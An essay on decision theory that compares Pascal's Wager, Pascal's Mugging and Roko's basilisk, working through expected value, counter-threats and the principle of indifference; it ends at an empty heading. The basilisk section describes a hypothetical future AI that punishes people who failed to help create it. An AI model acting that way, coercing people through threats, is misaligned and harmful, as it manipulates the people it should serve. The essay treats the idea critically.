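# Deciding Whether Threats from Unknown Future Agents Should Affect a Choice

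## The cases and the terms needed to judge them

A threat from an unknown future agent is a claim that someone who may one day exist will punish you, or withhold a great reward, depending on what you do now. Writers on decision theory, the study of how to choose well, usually approach such claims through three cases. Pascal's Wager, from the seventeenth century, concerns a God who rewards people for betting that he exists. Pascal's Mugging, from 2007, concerns a stranger who demands five dollars and claims to have magic powers. Roko's basilisk, from 2010, concerns a hypothetical future artificial intelligence.

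In all three cases, the stakes are enormous and the chance that the claim is true may be tiny, yet the usual rule for combining chances with stakes seems to favour giving in. Few people would hand over the five dollars. Explaining why they are right to refuse, if they are, is harder than it looks, and an explanation that works for one case may fail for another.

### Credence and expected value

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. If you think a coin is fair, your credence that it will land heads is 0.5. Two reasonable people can have different credences in the same claim because they have seen different evidence or weigh it differently.

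The expected value of an act is the sum of each possible outcome’s value multiplied by its probability. (Philosophers often write “expected utility”, where utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome.) A coin game in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy’s *Pascal’s Wager* shows how the sum works. You pay a dollar to play. If the coin lands heads you win three dollars, so you end up two dollars ahead, and if it lands tails you win nothing and are one dollar down. With a fair coin, and on the assumption that every dollar matters to you equally, the expected value of playing is

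(2 × ½) + (−1 × ½) = ½.

Not playing has an expected value of 0, so playing is the better choice. If the prize were cut to two dollars, the expected value of playing would be (1 × ½) + (−1 × ½) = 0, so playing and not playing would be equally good.

You should make about fifty dollars over a hundred games, though no single game leaves you fifty cents ahead. Much of the rule's appeal comes from cases like that, in which luck evens out over many games, but each offer in the three cases below is made only once.

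The rule also depends only on the expected value, not on how that value splits into a probability and a prize. This hardly matters for coins but matters a great deal here. If every dollar is worth the same to you, a certain three dollars, a one-in-a-million chance of three million dollars and a one-in-a-trillion chance of three trillion all count the same. However small the probability, a large enough prize can make up for it.

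### Pascal’s Wager

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal never finished the *Pensées*. The Wager comes from a note headed “Infinite—nothing”, one of those he left pinned together. Earlier writers had tried to prove that God exists. Pascal thought that reason could not settle the matter, and tried to show that believing is the best bet anyway.

In *Pensées*, Pascal compares the question of whether God exists to a coin spinning at the far end of an infinite distance. A sceptic in the text answers that the sensible thing is not to bet at all, and Pascal replies that “you must wager”. Someone who puts off the decision lives in the meantime as if they had bet against God. Likewise, for every threat in this subject, ignoring a demand has the same consequences as refusing it.

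Pascal first treats the chances as even, and then notices that he doesn’t need them to be. The stake is finite, a worldly life and its pleasures, and the prize is an eternity of happiness. Put in modern terms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does, let *p* be your credence that God exists. Let *f*₁ be the value of wagering for God if there is no God, and let *f*₂ and *f*₃ be the values of wagering against God if he exists and if he does not. All three of these are finite. Then

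- wagering for God has expected value (∞ × *p*) + *f*₁ × (1 − *p*) = ∞
- wagering against God has expected value *f*₂ × *p* + *f*₃ × (1 − *p*), which is finite.

So the first beats the second for any positive *p*. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that God exists gets the same answer as someone who thinks the chance is even. Only an atheist whose credence is exactly zero (or infinitesimal, if such a credence is possible) avoids this conclusion.

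This argument depends entirely on the infinite prize, and many of the standard objections challenge it. Some philosophers doubt that anything could have infinite value, or that a human being could appreciate an infinite reward. Most critics think the strongest objection is that other possible gods might reward quite different conduct. If infinity were the only source of the problem, though, a person could avoid it by leaving infinite values out of the calculation.

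### Pascal’s Mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, ruled out that escape in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). He imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside this world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. That number is finite but too large to picture.

The arrows are a notation devised by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, in which each extra arrow repeats the operation before it:

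- 3^3 is ordinary exponentiation, 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.
- 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), a tower of three threes, which equals 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987.
- 3^^^3 is a tower of threes 7,625,597,484,987 layers high. Writing it out in ordinary digits would take far more material than there are atoms in the known universe.
- 3^^^^3 goes one arrow further. Start with 3, build a tower of threes of that height, build another tower whose height is the number you have just reached, and carry on in this way for about 3^^^3 rounds.

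Yudkowsky grants that the stranger's story is fantastically improbable. Our world would have to be a simulation, run from somewhere with enough computing power for simulations of any finite size, and the stranger asking for five dollars would have to be in touch with whoever runs it. But the probability is not nearly as small as 3^^^^3 is large. Yudkowsky's example is a probability written as a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying it by 3^^^^3 still gives, for all practical purposes, 3^^^^3, so the expected loss of life far outweighs the loss of five dollars.

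He chose the odd notation because it can express a huge number in a few symbols. In some formal accounts of Occam's razor, a hypothesis has a starting probability that halves with each extra bit needed to state it, so a longer story is less likely. But "3^^^^3 people" takes hardly more symbols to state than "300 people". A mugger can therefore raise the stakes enormously while barely lowering the probability of his story, and on these accounts the stakes can always grow faster than the probability shrinks.

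Yudkowsky did not think that anyone should pay, and wrote that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality. He was troubled that he could not say which rule he was following when he refused, and that somebody might build a machine without it. A program written to multiply probabilities by values would pay a mugger whom a person would laugh off. He offered no solution and asked his readers for one.

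Two years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a short comic dialogue, *Pascal's mugging*, and changed the threat into a promise. A mugger stops Pascal in a dark alley but has forgotten his gun. He offers to bring ten times the contents of Pascal's wallet to his house tomorrow if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger is honest at perhaps one in a thousand, so the mugger raises his offer to two thousand times the contents.

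Pascal can reasonably answer that a bigger promise need not be a better offer, because his credence that the man will keep it falls as the promise grows. His wallet holds 10 livres, and he thinks the man is much less likely to come back with 20,000 livres than with 100.

The mugger then changes his approach. He says that he is an Operator of the Seventh Dimension and can grant any finite amount of happiness. Pascal’s credence that he has such powers is one in a quadrillion (a quadrillion is 10^15). His credence that the man has the powers and will also use them to keep any promise he makes, however extravagant, is one in 10 quadrillion. Only now does the mugger name the amount. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and a promise of 10 quadrillion extra happy days would make the deal exactly fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion:

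10^18 days × 10^−16 = 100 expected days, for a wallet worth one.

Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics, and hands it over.

Much of the reason Pascal loses is the order of the questions. He gives a single credence for every promise the mugger might make before hearing the actual promise, and so gives up the defence that had worked a minute earlier. Bostrom also makes assumptions about Pascal's preferences that leave him vulnerable. Pascal values two thousand happy days exactly twice as much as one thousand, sets no upper limit on value, is not averse to risk, and cares about distant days as much as near ones. Some readers will want to reject one of these assumptions, though few of them look foolish on their own. Pascal's last hope is that the trouble comes from some confusion about infinity, but this fails because the mugger's powers are “strictly finite”.

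The problem can arise without magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a later dialogue in the same style, the mugger relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act will affect it.

### Roko’s basilisk

On 23 July 2010 a user called Roko published a post on LessWrong, a community blog that Yudkowsky had founded. Roko suggested that a powerful future AI, built to carry out humanity's considered wishes, might punish people who had known about the dangers facing humanity and had not given everything they could to reduce them. The prospect of punishment was supposed to make people in the present try harder, and so make a good outcome more likely. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing it would supposedly put a person at risk.

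Roko meant this as an objection to the design and concluded that nobody should build an AI that reasons this way, according to the Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*. Outsiders later took his post to mean nearly the opposite, as an attempt to frighten people into supporting such a project.

An acausal threat comes from an agent that cannot communicate with you and relies on your reasoning about what it would do. A threat from an AI that does not exist yet would have to be of this kind, because the AI cannot send anyone a message. The Alignment Forum page explains the idea with an example in which Bob will come into existence after Alice has made her choice, but Alice has a complete copy of the program that will govern him. Suppose the program makes Bob do things Alice likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. Alice can read this in the program,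 so she seems to have a reason to leave the money even though Bob does not exist yet.

The story depends heavily on Alice's copy of the program. No human has anything like it for a future AI, and Yudkowsky has written that nobody, himself included, knows enough to put themselves in Alice's position, even on purpose. Other LessWrong users immediately objected that an AI that already exists would have no real reason for follow-through, meaning carrying out the harm after everyone has chosen.

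The post became famous because of the reaction to it. Roko had mentioned that one person had had terrible nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and the discussion under it, and banned the subject from the site. Wikipedia's *Roko's basilisk* says the ban lasted five years. Yudkowsky later described his outburst as foolish. He explained that he had thought Roko's version was obviously wrong, but was shocked that someone who believed he had found an idea that would harm its readers had published it. He also worried that some variant might be less obviously wrong. In 2014 he added that, so far as he knew, the basilisk did not work and had never harmed anyone in the way Roko described.

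The ban drew attention to the topic it was meant to suppress. Other websites took it up, the magazine *Slate* ran an article on it in 2014, and many people came to believe that LessWrong's users lived in fear of the basilisk. According to the Alignment Forum page, users had broadly rejected the argument from the beginning, and writers who claim otherwise have cited no evidence apart from the ban. The page comes from the same circle of people, who had an obvious interest in playing the affair down. An outside account, Beth Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), describes "uproar and anxiety" on the forum. Both descriptions can be true, because an argument can upset people who don't accept it, especially when a site's founder deletes it in a rage. A few users do seem to have taken it seriously. But most of the people who knew the underlying theory best, and so had the most reason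 to be afraid if the argument were sound, found it unconvincing. That may reassure readers who find the idea distressing.

### What you can know about each agent

Commentators often describe the basilisk as a version of Pascal's Wager with a computer in place of God, and the arithmetic is similar. But the three cases differ a good deal in the evidence available to a person.

The mugger is standing in front of you, so you can see that he has no gun, ask him questions and watch his face. You know what he wants because he has told you, and he will know whether you paid. His claim to have magic powers is very weak evidence that he has them, but Bostrom's mugger has a point when he insists that it must count a little.

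In Pascal's argument, God does not appear in person. When the sceptic asks whether there is any way to see the faces of the cards, Pascal answers, "Scripture and the rest". People disagree about how much the scriptures prove, but the bettor did not invent them, and they give a fairly definite account of what God wants and from whom. A person who has read them and wonders whether God might instead punish belief is adding a possibility that the texts do not support.

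The basilisk case has no speaker and no text behind it. Roko invented the whole story for a blog post, including the agent's character, its demand and the penalty. He could have imagined an AI with the opposite wishes, and any observation that counted against that version would count equally against the one he published. This doesn't make the probability zero. There may be general reasons to expect future agents to want some things more than others, but a person who only finds the scenario vivid has not yet given one.

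The stakes also vary: Pascal's prize is infinite, both muggings involve definite finite numbers, and Roko's penalty has no specified size. The victims in Yudkowsky's mugging are strangers, while the basilisk would harm the person who refused. This difference in victims doesn't affect the calculation as long as "harm to you" includes harm to other people whose welfare you care about.

### A worked example

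The arguments about these cases are easier to compare with a single set of modest numbers. Suppose you face a demand, whether a person delivers it or you only imagine it. If you comply, you lose *k* = 100 units of value for certain. The unit can be anything you like, such as an hour of ordinary contentment. The threat is the hypothesis that some agent will do you *H* = 10^15 units of harm if you do not comply, and will leave you alone if you do. The probability of this hypothesis, *pT*, is 10^−12, or one in a trillion.

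That one figure has to cover every step in the story. The agent must exist at some time, want this particular thing from you, learn what you did, and then follow through. If you gave it one chance in ten thousand of existing, one in ten thousand of making this demand if it existed, and one in ten thousand of learning of your refusal and punishing it if it made the demand, the product would be 10^−12. These figures only illustrate the structure of the problem. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, and a real person might be unable to say whether one in a trillion is closer to the truth than one in a quintillion.

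The outcomes are these:

| | The threat is real | The threat is not real |
|---|---|---|
| You refuse | −10^15 | 0 |
| You comply | −100 | −100 |

Refusing has an expected value of −(10^−12 × 10^15) = −1,000 units. Complying has an expected value of −100. Complying therefore comes out 900 units better, and in general its advantage over refusing is

*pT* × *H* − *k*.

On this reckoning, you should refuse only if your credence in the threat is below *k*/*H*, which here is 10^−13. Lowering your credence once doesn't protect you against stakes that can grow without limit. Suppose you decide that one in a trillion was too high and settle on 10^−14. The expected harm of refusing drops to 10 units, and refusing is now better by 90. But if someone then multiplies the threatened harm by a hundred, the expected harm returns to 1,000. To protect you, the probability would have to fall at least as fast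 as the threat grew, as Pascal's credence did in the alley until he agreed to fix it in advance.

The calculation also assumes that your decision doesn't change the probability, just as betting doesn't affect the coin in the dollar game. That is a safe assumption about the mugger's magic powers, since whether he has them doesn't depend on what you decide. It is less safe for an acausal threat, because the later agent's reason for making one is supposed to depend on how people like you respond.

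The table has a column for an agent who harms people for refusing, but none for an agent who would do the same harm to people for complying. The second hypothesis is a counter-threat, and *pC* is the total probability of all counter-threats. Leaving them out amounts to setting *pC* at zero, and the 900-unit advantage depends on that assumption.

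## Put the opposite threats into the calculation

A counter-threat adds a column to the table. Suppose there may also be an agent who will do you the same 10^15 units of harm if you comply and leave you alone if you refuse.

| | The threat is real | The counter-threat is real | Neither is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| You refuse | −10^15 | 0 | 0 |
| You comply | −100 | −10^15 − 100 | −100 |

Refusing has an expected value of −*pT* × *H*, as before. Complying costs you *k* in every column and also exposes you to the counter-threat, so its expected value is −*k* − *pC* × *H*. Complying is therefore the better choice only if

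(*pT* − *pC*) × *H* > *k*.

If *pC* is zero, this is the earlier formula. If *pC* equals *pT*, the two enormous harms cancel, leaving only the hundred units you lose by complying, so you should refuse.

Most of the difficulty lies between those two cases. Dividing both sides by *H* shows that you should comply only if *pT* exceeds *pC* by more than *k*/*H*, which here is 10^−13. Since *pT* is 10^−12, refusing is right only if *pC* is at least 9 × 10^−13, or 90% of *pT*.

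| *pC* as a share of *pT* | Advantage of complying, in units |
|---|---|
| 0 | 900 |
| 50% | 400 |
| 80% | 100 |
| 90% | 0 |
| 100% | −100 |
| 120% | −300 |

So pointing out that the opposite is also possible isn't enough to answer a threat. Even if the opposite is half as likely as the threat, the calculation still favors complying. The larger the threatened harm, the closer the two probabilities must be to justify refusing. If the harm were 10^18 units instead of 10^15, *pC* would have to reach 99.99% of *pT*, and for a harm on the scale of 3^^^^3, it would have to match *pT* almost exactly.

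The formula assumes that both agents would do the same amount of harm. If they wouldn't, the calculation has to multiply each harm by its own probability, so a counter-threat half as likely as the threat but twice as bad would cancel it. A reward for refusing has the same effect as a punishment for complying, because only the difference between the two rows matters. For the same reason, an agent who would harm you whatever you did makes no difference to the choice.

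### From the imam to the sceptic's god

The idea is much older than the formula. According to *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* (Pasternack, 2012), the French philosophers Denis Diderot and Voltaire both complained in the mid-eighteenth century that Pascal had considered only one of the gods a person might bet on. Diderot remarked that an imam could reason this way just as well. Philosophers now call this the many-gods objection.

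Diderot's remark is a problem for anyone who wants the Wager to recommend Christianity in particular, but it doesn't help someone who would rather not bet on any god. The philosopher Craig Duncan shows why in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* (a different paper with the same main title). His table includes one god who saves only Christians and another who saves only Muslims, so Christians and Muslims each have some chance of an infinite reward, while non-theists have none. Similarly, if two muggers each demand your wallet, not knowing whom to pay isn't a reason to keep it.

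The non-theist could add a god who saves everyone, but Duncan thinks a defender of the Wager has a good answer. That god and the god who favours Christians would both save Christians, but only the first would save non-theists, so non-theism is still the riskier bet.

The non-theist needs a god who saves non-theists and annihilates theists. David Hume came close to this idea in his *Dialogues* (1779), though he wasn't discussing Pascal. He suggested that if a god were inclined to take offence at human folly, only philosophical sceptics would deserve that god's compassion. Duncan reports that the English critic Leslie Stephen seems to have been the first to use such a god against the Wager, in 1898.

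Later philosophers produced several versions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* describes a "Professor's God", who rewards people for humbly remaining sceptical when they lack evidence and punishes those who take up religion out of self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention Michael Martin's 1983 "perverse master", who punishes people who wager for him and rewards people who don't. Martin's god is a counter-threat in the sense used here because he attaches the opposite consequence to the same act.

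Some defenders of the Wager have tried to keep such gods out of the table. Jeff Jordan argues that a person may ignore any god without a living religious tradition behind it. Pasternack also wants to defend the Wager, but he finds this unconvincing because tradition supported the belief that demons spread disease for centuries. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what could justify leaving out a possibility merely because it is unlikely, when the stakes are so high. This is a particular problem for anyone who recommends complying with a one-in-a-trillion threat, since a cut-off that removed an equally unlikely counter-threat would also remove the threat.

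Pasternack prefers to exclude gods by appealing to what betting involves. He argues that nobody can sincerely wager on a god who forbids wagering, because placing the bet would break the god's rule. That seems right, and it means you couldn't win such a god's favour by calculation. But a counter-threat doesn't require anyone to bet on the agent behind it. If a god who punishes wagering exists, wagering on any other god puts you in danger, and that danger belongs in the row for complying whether or not you would ever worship him.

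Graham Oppy's *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* describes a god of roughly this kind, who rewards virtue but never rewards an act based on Pascalian calculation. Oppy finds it easy to understand why a god who respects rationality and integrity would do this, though he admits there may be something paradoxical about considering such a god when deciding how to bet.

### Whether any chance at all is enough

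If the reward is infinite, the mere possibility of a god who favours sceptics seems to defeat the Wager. By Pascal's own arithmetic, being a non-theist has infinite expected value if there is any chance that such a god exists. The non-theist only has to admit that the probability isn't zero. He doesn't have to believe in this god, which would make him a theist of a sort. Duncan calls this the ambitious version of the objection.

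Duncan thinks it fails, and uses two lotteries to explain why. An urn holds a million marbles, one white and the rest black. A SAFE BET ticket wins if someone draws a black marble, and a LONG SHOT ticket wins if someone draws the white one. If the prize is a million dollars, everyone would choose SAFE BET. Raising the prize to a trillion units of happiness only makes the choice clearer. But if the prize is infinite happiness, both tickets have infinite expected value, and the usual rule gives no reason to prefer the ticket that wins 999,999 times in a million.

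That is absurd, so something must be wrong with a calculation in which the probabilities don't matter. Once they matter, the non-theist can no longer rely on a tiny probability.

At least two changes would repair the calculation. George Schlesinger and Jordan add a rule that, among options with infinite expected value, a person should choose the one most likely to deliver the infinite reward. Duncan prefers to represent salvation by a finite number large enough to far outweigh every worldly good. With a finite prize, SAFE BET is worth almost a million times as much as LONG SHOT, as it should be.

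The philosopher Alan Hájek objected to finite values of this kind because a perfect God would not offer a reward that he could have made larger. Rival sects might also compete by claiming that their own gods offer ever larger rewards. Duncan replies that both objections depend on taking the number too literally. He uses it only to say that nothing in this life compares with salvation, and doesn't claim to measure how good salvation is.

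The ambitious objection does not apply when the stakes are finite, as they are in both versions of Pascal's Mugging. If the counter-threat in the worked example has a probability of 10^−20, it reduces the 900-unit advantage of complying by 10^−20 × 10^15, or one hundred-thousandth of a unit.

### Duncan's condition

Duncan's table looks like this when salvation has a finite value. *H* stands for Heaven, and each *f* is an ordinary finite amount of worldly value.

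| | Christian-favouring god | Muslim-favouring god | Sceptic-favouring god | No god |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose Christianity | *H* | *f*₁ | *f*₂ | *f*₃ |
| Choose Islam | *f*₄ | *H* | *f*₅ | *f*₆ |
| Choose non-theism | *f*₇ | *f*₈ | *H* | *f*₉ |

To compare Christianity with non-theism, multiply each entry by the probability of its column and subtract the bottom row from the top one. The Muslim-favouring god contributes only ordinary values, because neither the Christian nor the non-theist wins if he exists. The large terms that remain are *H* × *p*(Christian) on one side and *H* × *p*(sceptic) on the other, where these are the probabilities of the gods who favour each group. Christianity has the higher expected value only if

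*p*(Christian) − *p*(sceptic) > *fa*/*H*.

Here *fa* combines all the ordinary values, each weighted by its probability. It is roughly what a person can expect to give up in this life by choosing Christianity over non-theism. The condition is therefore the comply-or-refuse formula divided by *H*, with *fa* in place of *k*.

Duncan's *H* is as large as it needs to be, though, which makes his condition much stricter for someone who wants to refuse. In the worked example *k*/*H* is 10^−13, so you can think the threat slightly more likely than the counter-threat and still be right to refuse. In Duncan's version *fa*/*H* is so close to zero that there is no such margin, and the choice depends entirely on which of the two opposed gods is more probable. If the Christian-favouring god has a probability of 0.00002 and the sceptic-favouring god 0.00001, Christian belief is incomparably the better bet,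 even though both gods are very unlikely.

### The modest objection

Most people would say the Christian-favouring god is more probable, since he at least has a scripture. Duncan accepts that this is an advantage but thinks it is a very small one. He says that the Gospels contradict each other in places, that people who hadn't witnessed the events wrote them down decades later, and that other religions have their own scriptures and miracles. He doesn't try to settle how good the evidence is, and invites readers who rate it more highly to see what follows if he is right.

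Even very weak evidence would defeat the non-theist, however, unless something on the other side offset it. Duncan looks for that offset in morality. Both gods deny people an incomparable good because of morally innocent beliefs, and he argues that a morally perfect being wouldn't do that. Philip Quinn had replied to arguments of this kind that salvation is a gift nobody deserves, so nobody can complain of not receiving it. Duncan answers by imagining a teacher who gives Halloween candy to every child in her class except one, because that child has red hair and she dislikes red hair. None of the children deserved candy, but she has still treated the red-haired child badly.

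If he is right, a morally perfect god who saves only people with certain beliefs may be a contradiction in terms. But Duncan can't be certain of the argument, so he gives the Christian-favouring god and the sceptic-favouring god each a probability above zero, but at most a small fraction of 1%.

He then argues that the sceptic-favouring god behaves a little less badly. People turn to the Wager when they lack enough evidence to believe in God, so only the non-theists among them are following the evidence. A god who saved only non-theists would at least be rewarding a kind of intellectual virtue, unlike a god who provided too little evidence for Christianity and then saved only Christians.

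Duncan doubts that anyone can weigh scripture, which favours one god, against morality, which favours the other, precisely enough to say that one god is, for example, 0.001% more likely to exist. He concludes that people cannot judge either god more probable, and that the Wager is indeterminate, supporting neither belief nor non-belief. He thinks this modest objection succeeds where the ambitious one failed. *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* reaches a similar result with a shorter argument. Without infinite values, the outcome depends on the exact probability and the exact reward, and Oppy sees no reason to prefer any one choice of these numbers.

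Duncan puts a lot of weight on how improbable both gods are, but that can't be what makes the comparison impossible, since two tiny probabilities can still be easy to rank. Two lottery tickets give twice the chance of winning that one does, however many tickets there are. His case is hard because the reasons on the two sides are of different kinds, with no common scale. A reader who thinks that the Gospels are fairly good evidence, or that the moral argument is weak, won't find the two sides so evenly matched.

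Comparing the gods one pair at a time is also a problem. Duncan considers a god who saves all theists, and replies that such a god is not clearly more probable than the sceptic-favouring one. But either the Christian-favouring god or the theist-favouring god would save a Christian, so the non-theist has to match their combined probability. If the three gods were equally likely, Christianity would be well ahead. The non-theist can add more possibilities, such as Oppy's god, or the atheistic form of Buddhism that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, in which only people who clear their minds of thoughts, including thoughts of God, attain nirvana. These may restore the balance or tip it the other way. *pT* and *pC* are totals, and nobody has a complete list of what should go into either.

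### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, apply the same idea to Pascal's Mugging by continuing Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal has tried several ways of adjusting his probabilities to keep his wallet, and the mugger has answered each one. A stranger then asks Pascal to suppose that he turns down the mugger's 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss, and that someone else in the alley gives him the same number precisely because he did. The mugger calls this outlandish. Pascal replies that he thought they were reluctant to give anything possible a probability of zero.

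In Bostrom's version, accepting the offer was worth 100 expected days, and Pascal gave up a wallet worth one day. If refusing carries an equal chance of an equal reward, it is also worth 100 expected days, and Pascal keeps his wallet. Hiller and Hasan call this the "many muggers" response, after the many-gods objection. They acknowledge that Yudkowsky rejected this kind of solution in 2007.

They use what they call decision-theoretic salience to explain how the mugger fools people. A possibility is salient when a person has included it in the calculation, either individually or as one of a long series covered by a single formula. The mugger makes his offer and so gets Pascal to include a remote possibility that favors paying. Other remote possibilities favor not paying, but nobody has mentioned them, so Pascal leaves them out. This omission is his mistake, and he can correct it without giving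 up expected value.

Pascal first suggests that every scenario that breaks the laws of nature might be equally unlikely. The stranger rejects this, because some of these scenarios are combinations of others, and a combination is normally less likely than any of its parts. He proposes a weaker claim: for each remote outcome that paying makes more likely, there is another, equally probable and equally valuable, that not paying makes more likely. For example, the wallet might grow wings and land in the mugger's sink if Pascal hands it over, but for all anyone can tell, it is just as likely to grow wings and land in Pascal's own sink if he keeps it. Pascal can then leave both outcomes in every such pair out of his calculation.

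Hiller and Hasan insist that this doesn't permit anyone to ignore small probabilities whenever they are inconvenient, and that ignoring a possibility merely because it is unlikely is irrational. For example, driving a car slightly raises the risk that the climate will do serious harm. The emissions also have a slight chance of doing some good, but harm is more likely, so the two chances don't cancel out and the driver ought to count the risk.

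The mugger tries to use this against them by dividing an ordinary danger into tiny pieces. For example, he might knock Pascal out in ten seconds, or in ten seconds and one quadrillionth. Each possibility is absurdly unlikely, so he asks why Pascal shouldn't ignore them all. The stranger replies that moving away makes every one of them less likely. Standing still has no matching advantage to cancel this, so the possibilities count however unlikely they are, and Pascal steps back.

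The test is therefore whether a possibility has an opposite, and Hiller and Hasan accept that people must apply it case by case. They say it answers *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, in which the mugger appeals to the long-term future, only to the extent that the tiny risks to future people have opposites. They believe at least some do, but leave the argument for another occasion.

### Whether pairing shows that the two sides are equal

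If every remote possibility had a partner with the same value and the same probability, the two sides would cancel and Pascal should keep his wallet. But it is hard to establish that the probabilities are the same. You can easily think of a partner by reversing the condition in the mugger's promise, but this shows only that the partner is possible. Suppose that for every reward the mugger might give Pascal for paying, a stranger might give him the same reward for refusing, but each stranger is half as likely to do it. Every possibility has a partner, yet paying is still worth 100 expected days and refusing only 50.

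The rewards for refusing would also have to be at least 99% as likely as the rewards for paying, because Pascal gives up one day out of an expected 100 if he pays. Hiller and Hasan don't claim to have measured the probabilities that precisely. Their stranger concedes that some of these possibilities may be objectively more likely than others, and says only that Pascal has “no reason” to give one side the greater expected value.

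Failing to notice a difference is sometimes good evidence that the difference is small. If you lift two suitcases and can't tell which is heavier, their weights are probably close, because you would have felt a large difference. But nobody has any experience of beings from the Seventh Dimension that would show whether they prefer to reward payment or refusal, so one preference might be ten times as likely as the other and Pascal couldn't tell.

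Hiller and Hasan could reasonably reply that expected value uses a person's credences, which don't have to match any hidden fact about the world. Suppose someone hands you a bent coin and you have no idea whether the bend favours heads or tails. You know the coin probably isn't fair, but you would still give heads a credence of 0.5, because you have no reason to go higher or lower. In the same way, Pascal could admit that one side is probably more likely than the other and still give them equal credence, since he can't say which. He would then be right to keep his wallet.

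This reply depends on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities you have no reason to distinguish. The mugger protests that you do have a reason, because he is present and has given his word, while the rival benefactors are idle speculation. If his promise is even slight evidence that he will deliver, the two sides aren't symmetrical. Hiller and Hasan answer that a being with such powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet, so the promise may not count in the mugger's favour at all. The reply needs an argument like this about the evidence, because pairing opposite possibilities doesn't show that they are equally probable.

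### Two different verdicts

Both papers conclude that a person doesn't have to give in, but their reasons differ in a way that affects what the person should do.

Hiller and Hasan hold that Pascal has no reason to favour either side, so he gives them equal weight and decides by the certain loss from complying. In the worked example, *pT* − *pC* is zero, so complying is worse by 100 units and you are required to refuse. The same is true even if complying costs only a penny.

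Duncan thinks there are reasons on both sides and that nobody can say how they balance. Suppose you can judge only that *pT* − *pC* is between −5 × 10^−13 and 5 × 10^−13. Complying could then be anywhere from 600 units worse than refusing to 400 units better. You have no reason to choose zero over the other values in the range, and the 100 units you lose by complying are too few to settle the question. Duncan says that the sceptic may reject the Wager's conclusion and that the believer can't use the Wager to support belief, but he doesn't say that expected value favours the sceptic. Someone in this position needs another rule for choosing, because the calculation gives no single answer.

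The two verdicts suit different evidence, and Duncan relies on both. His moral argument doesn't apply to morally imperfect gods, because an imperfect god might well be unfair. Christian scripture doesn't support such a god either, since it describes a perfect one. That leaves no evidence on either side, so he says there is no reason to think an imperfect god who favours Christians is any more likely than one who favours sceptics. Hiller and Hasan say much the same about the mugger.

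Roko's basilisk, as he first described it, resembles the case of the imperfect gods, because nothing favours either the threat or its opposite. It would be more like Duncan's main case if there were a specific reason to expect future agents to punish people for refusing and another specific reason to expect the reverse.

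## Check whether ignorance justifies equal probabilities

Someone who decides that an imagined threat and its opposite cancel has usually noticed only that nothing seems to favour either. People describe this situation in three ways, often without realising that they mean different things:

- The threat and the counter-threat are equally probable.
- You have no reason to think one more probable than the other.
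- You cannot compare their probabilities.

The term (*pT* − *pC*) × *H* is zero, leaving the certain loss from complying to settle the choice, only if the two probabilities are equal. Having no reason to favour one side is a fact about your evidence, and you need a further principle to infer equal probabilities from it. If you can't compare the probabilities at all, you can't use the formula to choose.

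You can tell equal probabilities from probabilities you can't compare by considering a little extra evidence. Suppose *pT* and *pC* are both exactly 10^−12, and you learn something that raises *pT* by a fifth. *pT* now exceeds *pC* by 2 × 10^−13, and complying goes from 100 units worse than refusing to 100 units better. But suppose you couldn't say whether the threat was ten times as likely as the counter-threat or a tenth as likely. Raising the threat's probability by a fifth would still leave you unable to rank them, which shows that you didn't consider them equally likely to begin with.

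### The principle of indifference

The bent coin in the last section got its credence of 0.5 from the principle of indifference. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), states it using the idea of evidential symmetry, which holds between two claims when you have no more reason to believe one than the other. Take a set of claims of which only one can be true, and suppose your evidence is symmetric between them. Then, on the assumption that one of them is true, you should give each the same credence. In symbols,

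*C*(*Qᵢ* | *Q*) = *C*(*Qⱼ* | *Q*) for every *i* and *j*,

where *Q*₁, *Q*₂ and so on are the claims, *Q* is the claim that one of them is true, and *C*(*Qᵢ* | *Q*) is your credence in *Qᵢ* on the assumption that *Q* is true.

That assumption limits how you can use the principle. You might use it to divide your credence equally between a threat and a counter-threat, but you can't use it to work out whether their combined probability is one in ten or one in a trillion.

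The coin example shows why the principle is appealing. If someone had a credence of 0.9 in heads but admitted she had no reason to favour heads, it would be hard to take her seriously.

The principle can give conflicting probabilities when the possibilities can be listed in more than one way. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and you know only that each cover is a single colour. The cover is either red or not red, so the chance of red seems to be ½. But it is also either red, green, blue, yellow or something else, which makes the chance 1/5, as Greaves points out in her lecture slides. You can't solve this by insisting on the full list of colours, because there is no single full list. Some people would count turquoise as a separate colour, and others would call it a shade of blue.

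Quantities that vary smoothly cause the same problem. Suppose a friend drove 60 miles in somewhere between one and two hours. If you treat every time in that range as equally likely, there is a ½ chance that she took more than an hour and a half, which means she averaged less than 40 miles per hour. But you also know that her average speed was between 30 and 60 miles per hour. If you treat every speed in that range as equally likely, the chance that she averaged less than 40 is only ⅓. Time and speed are both natural measures, and if you know nothing else about the journey, you have no reason to prefer one.

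### Dividing up the threats

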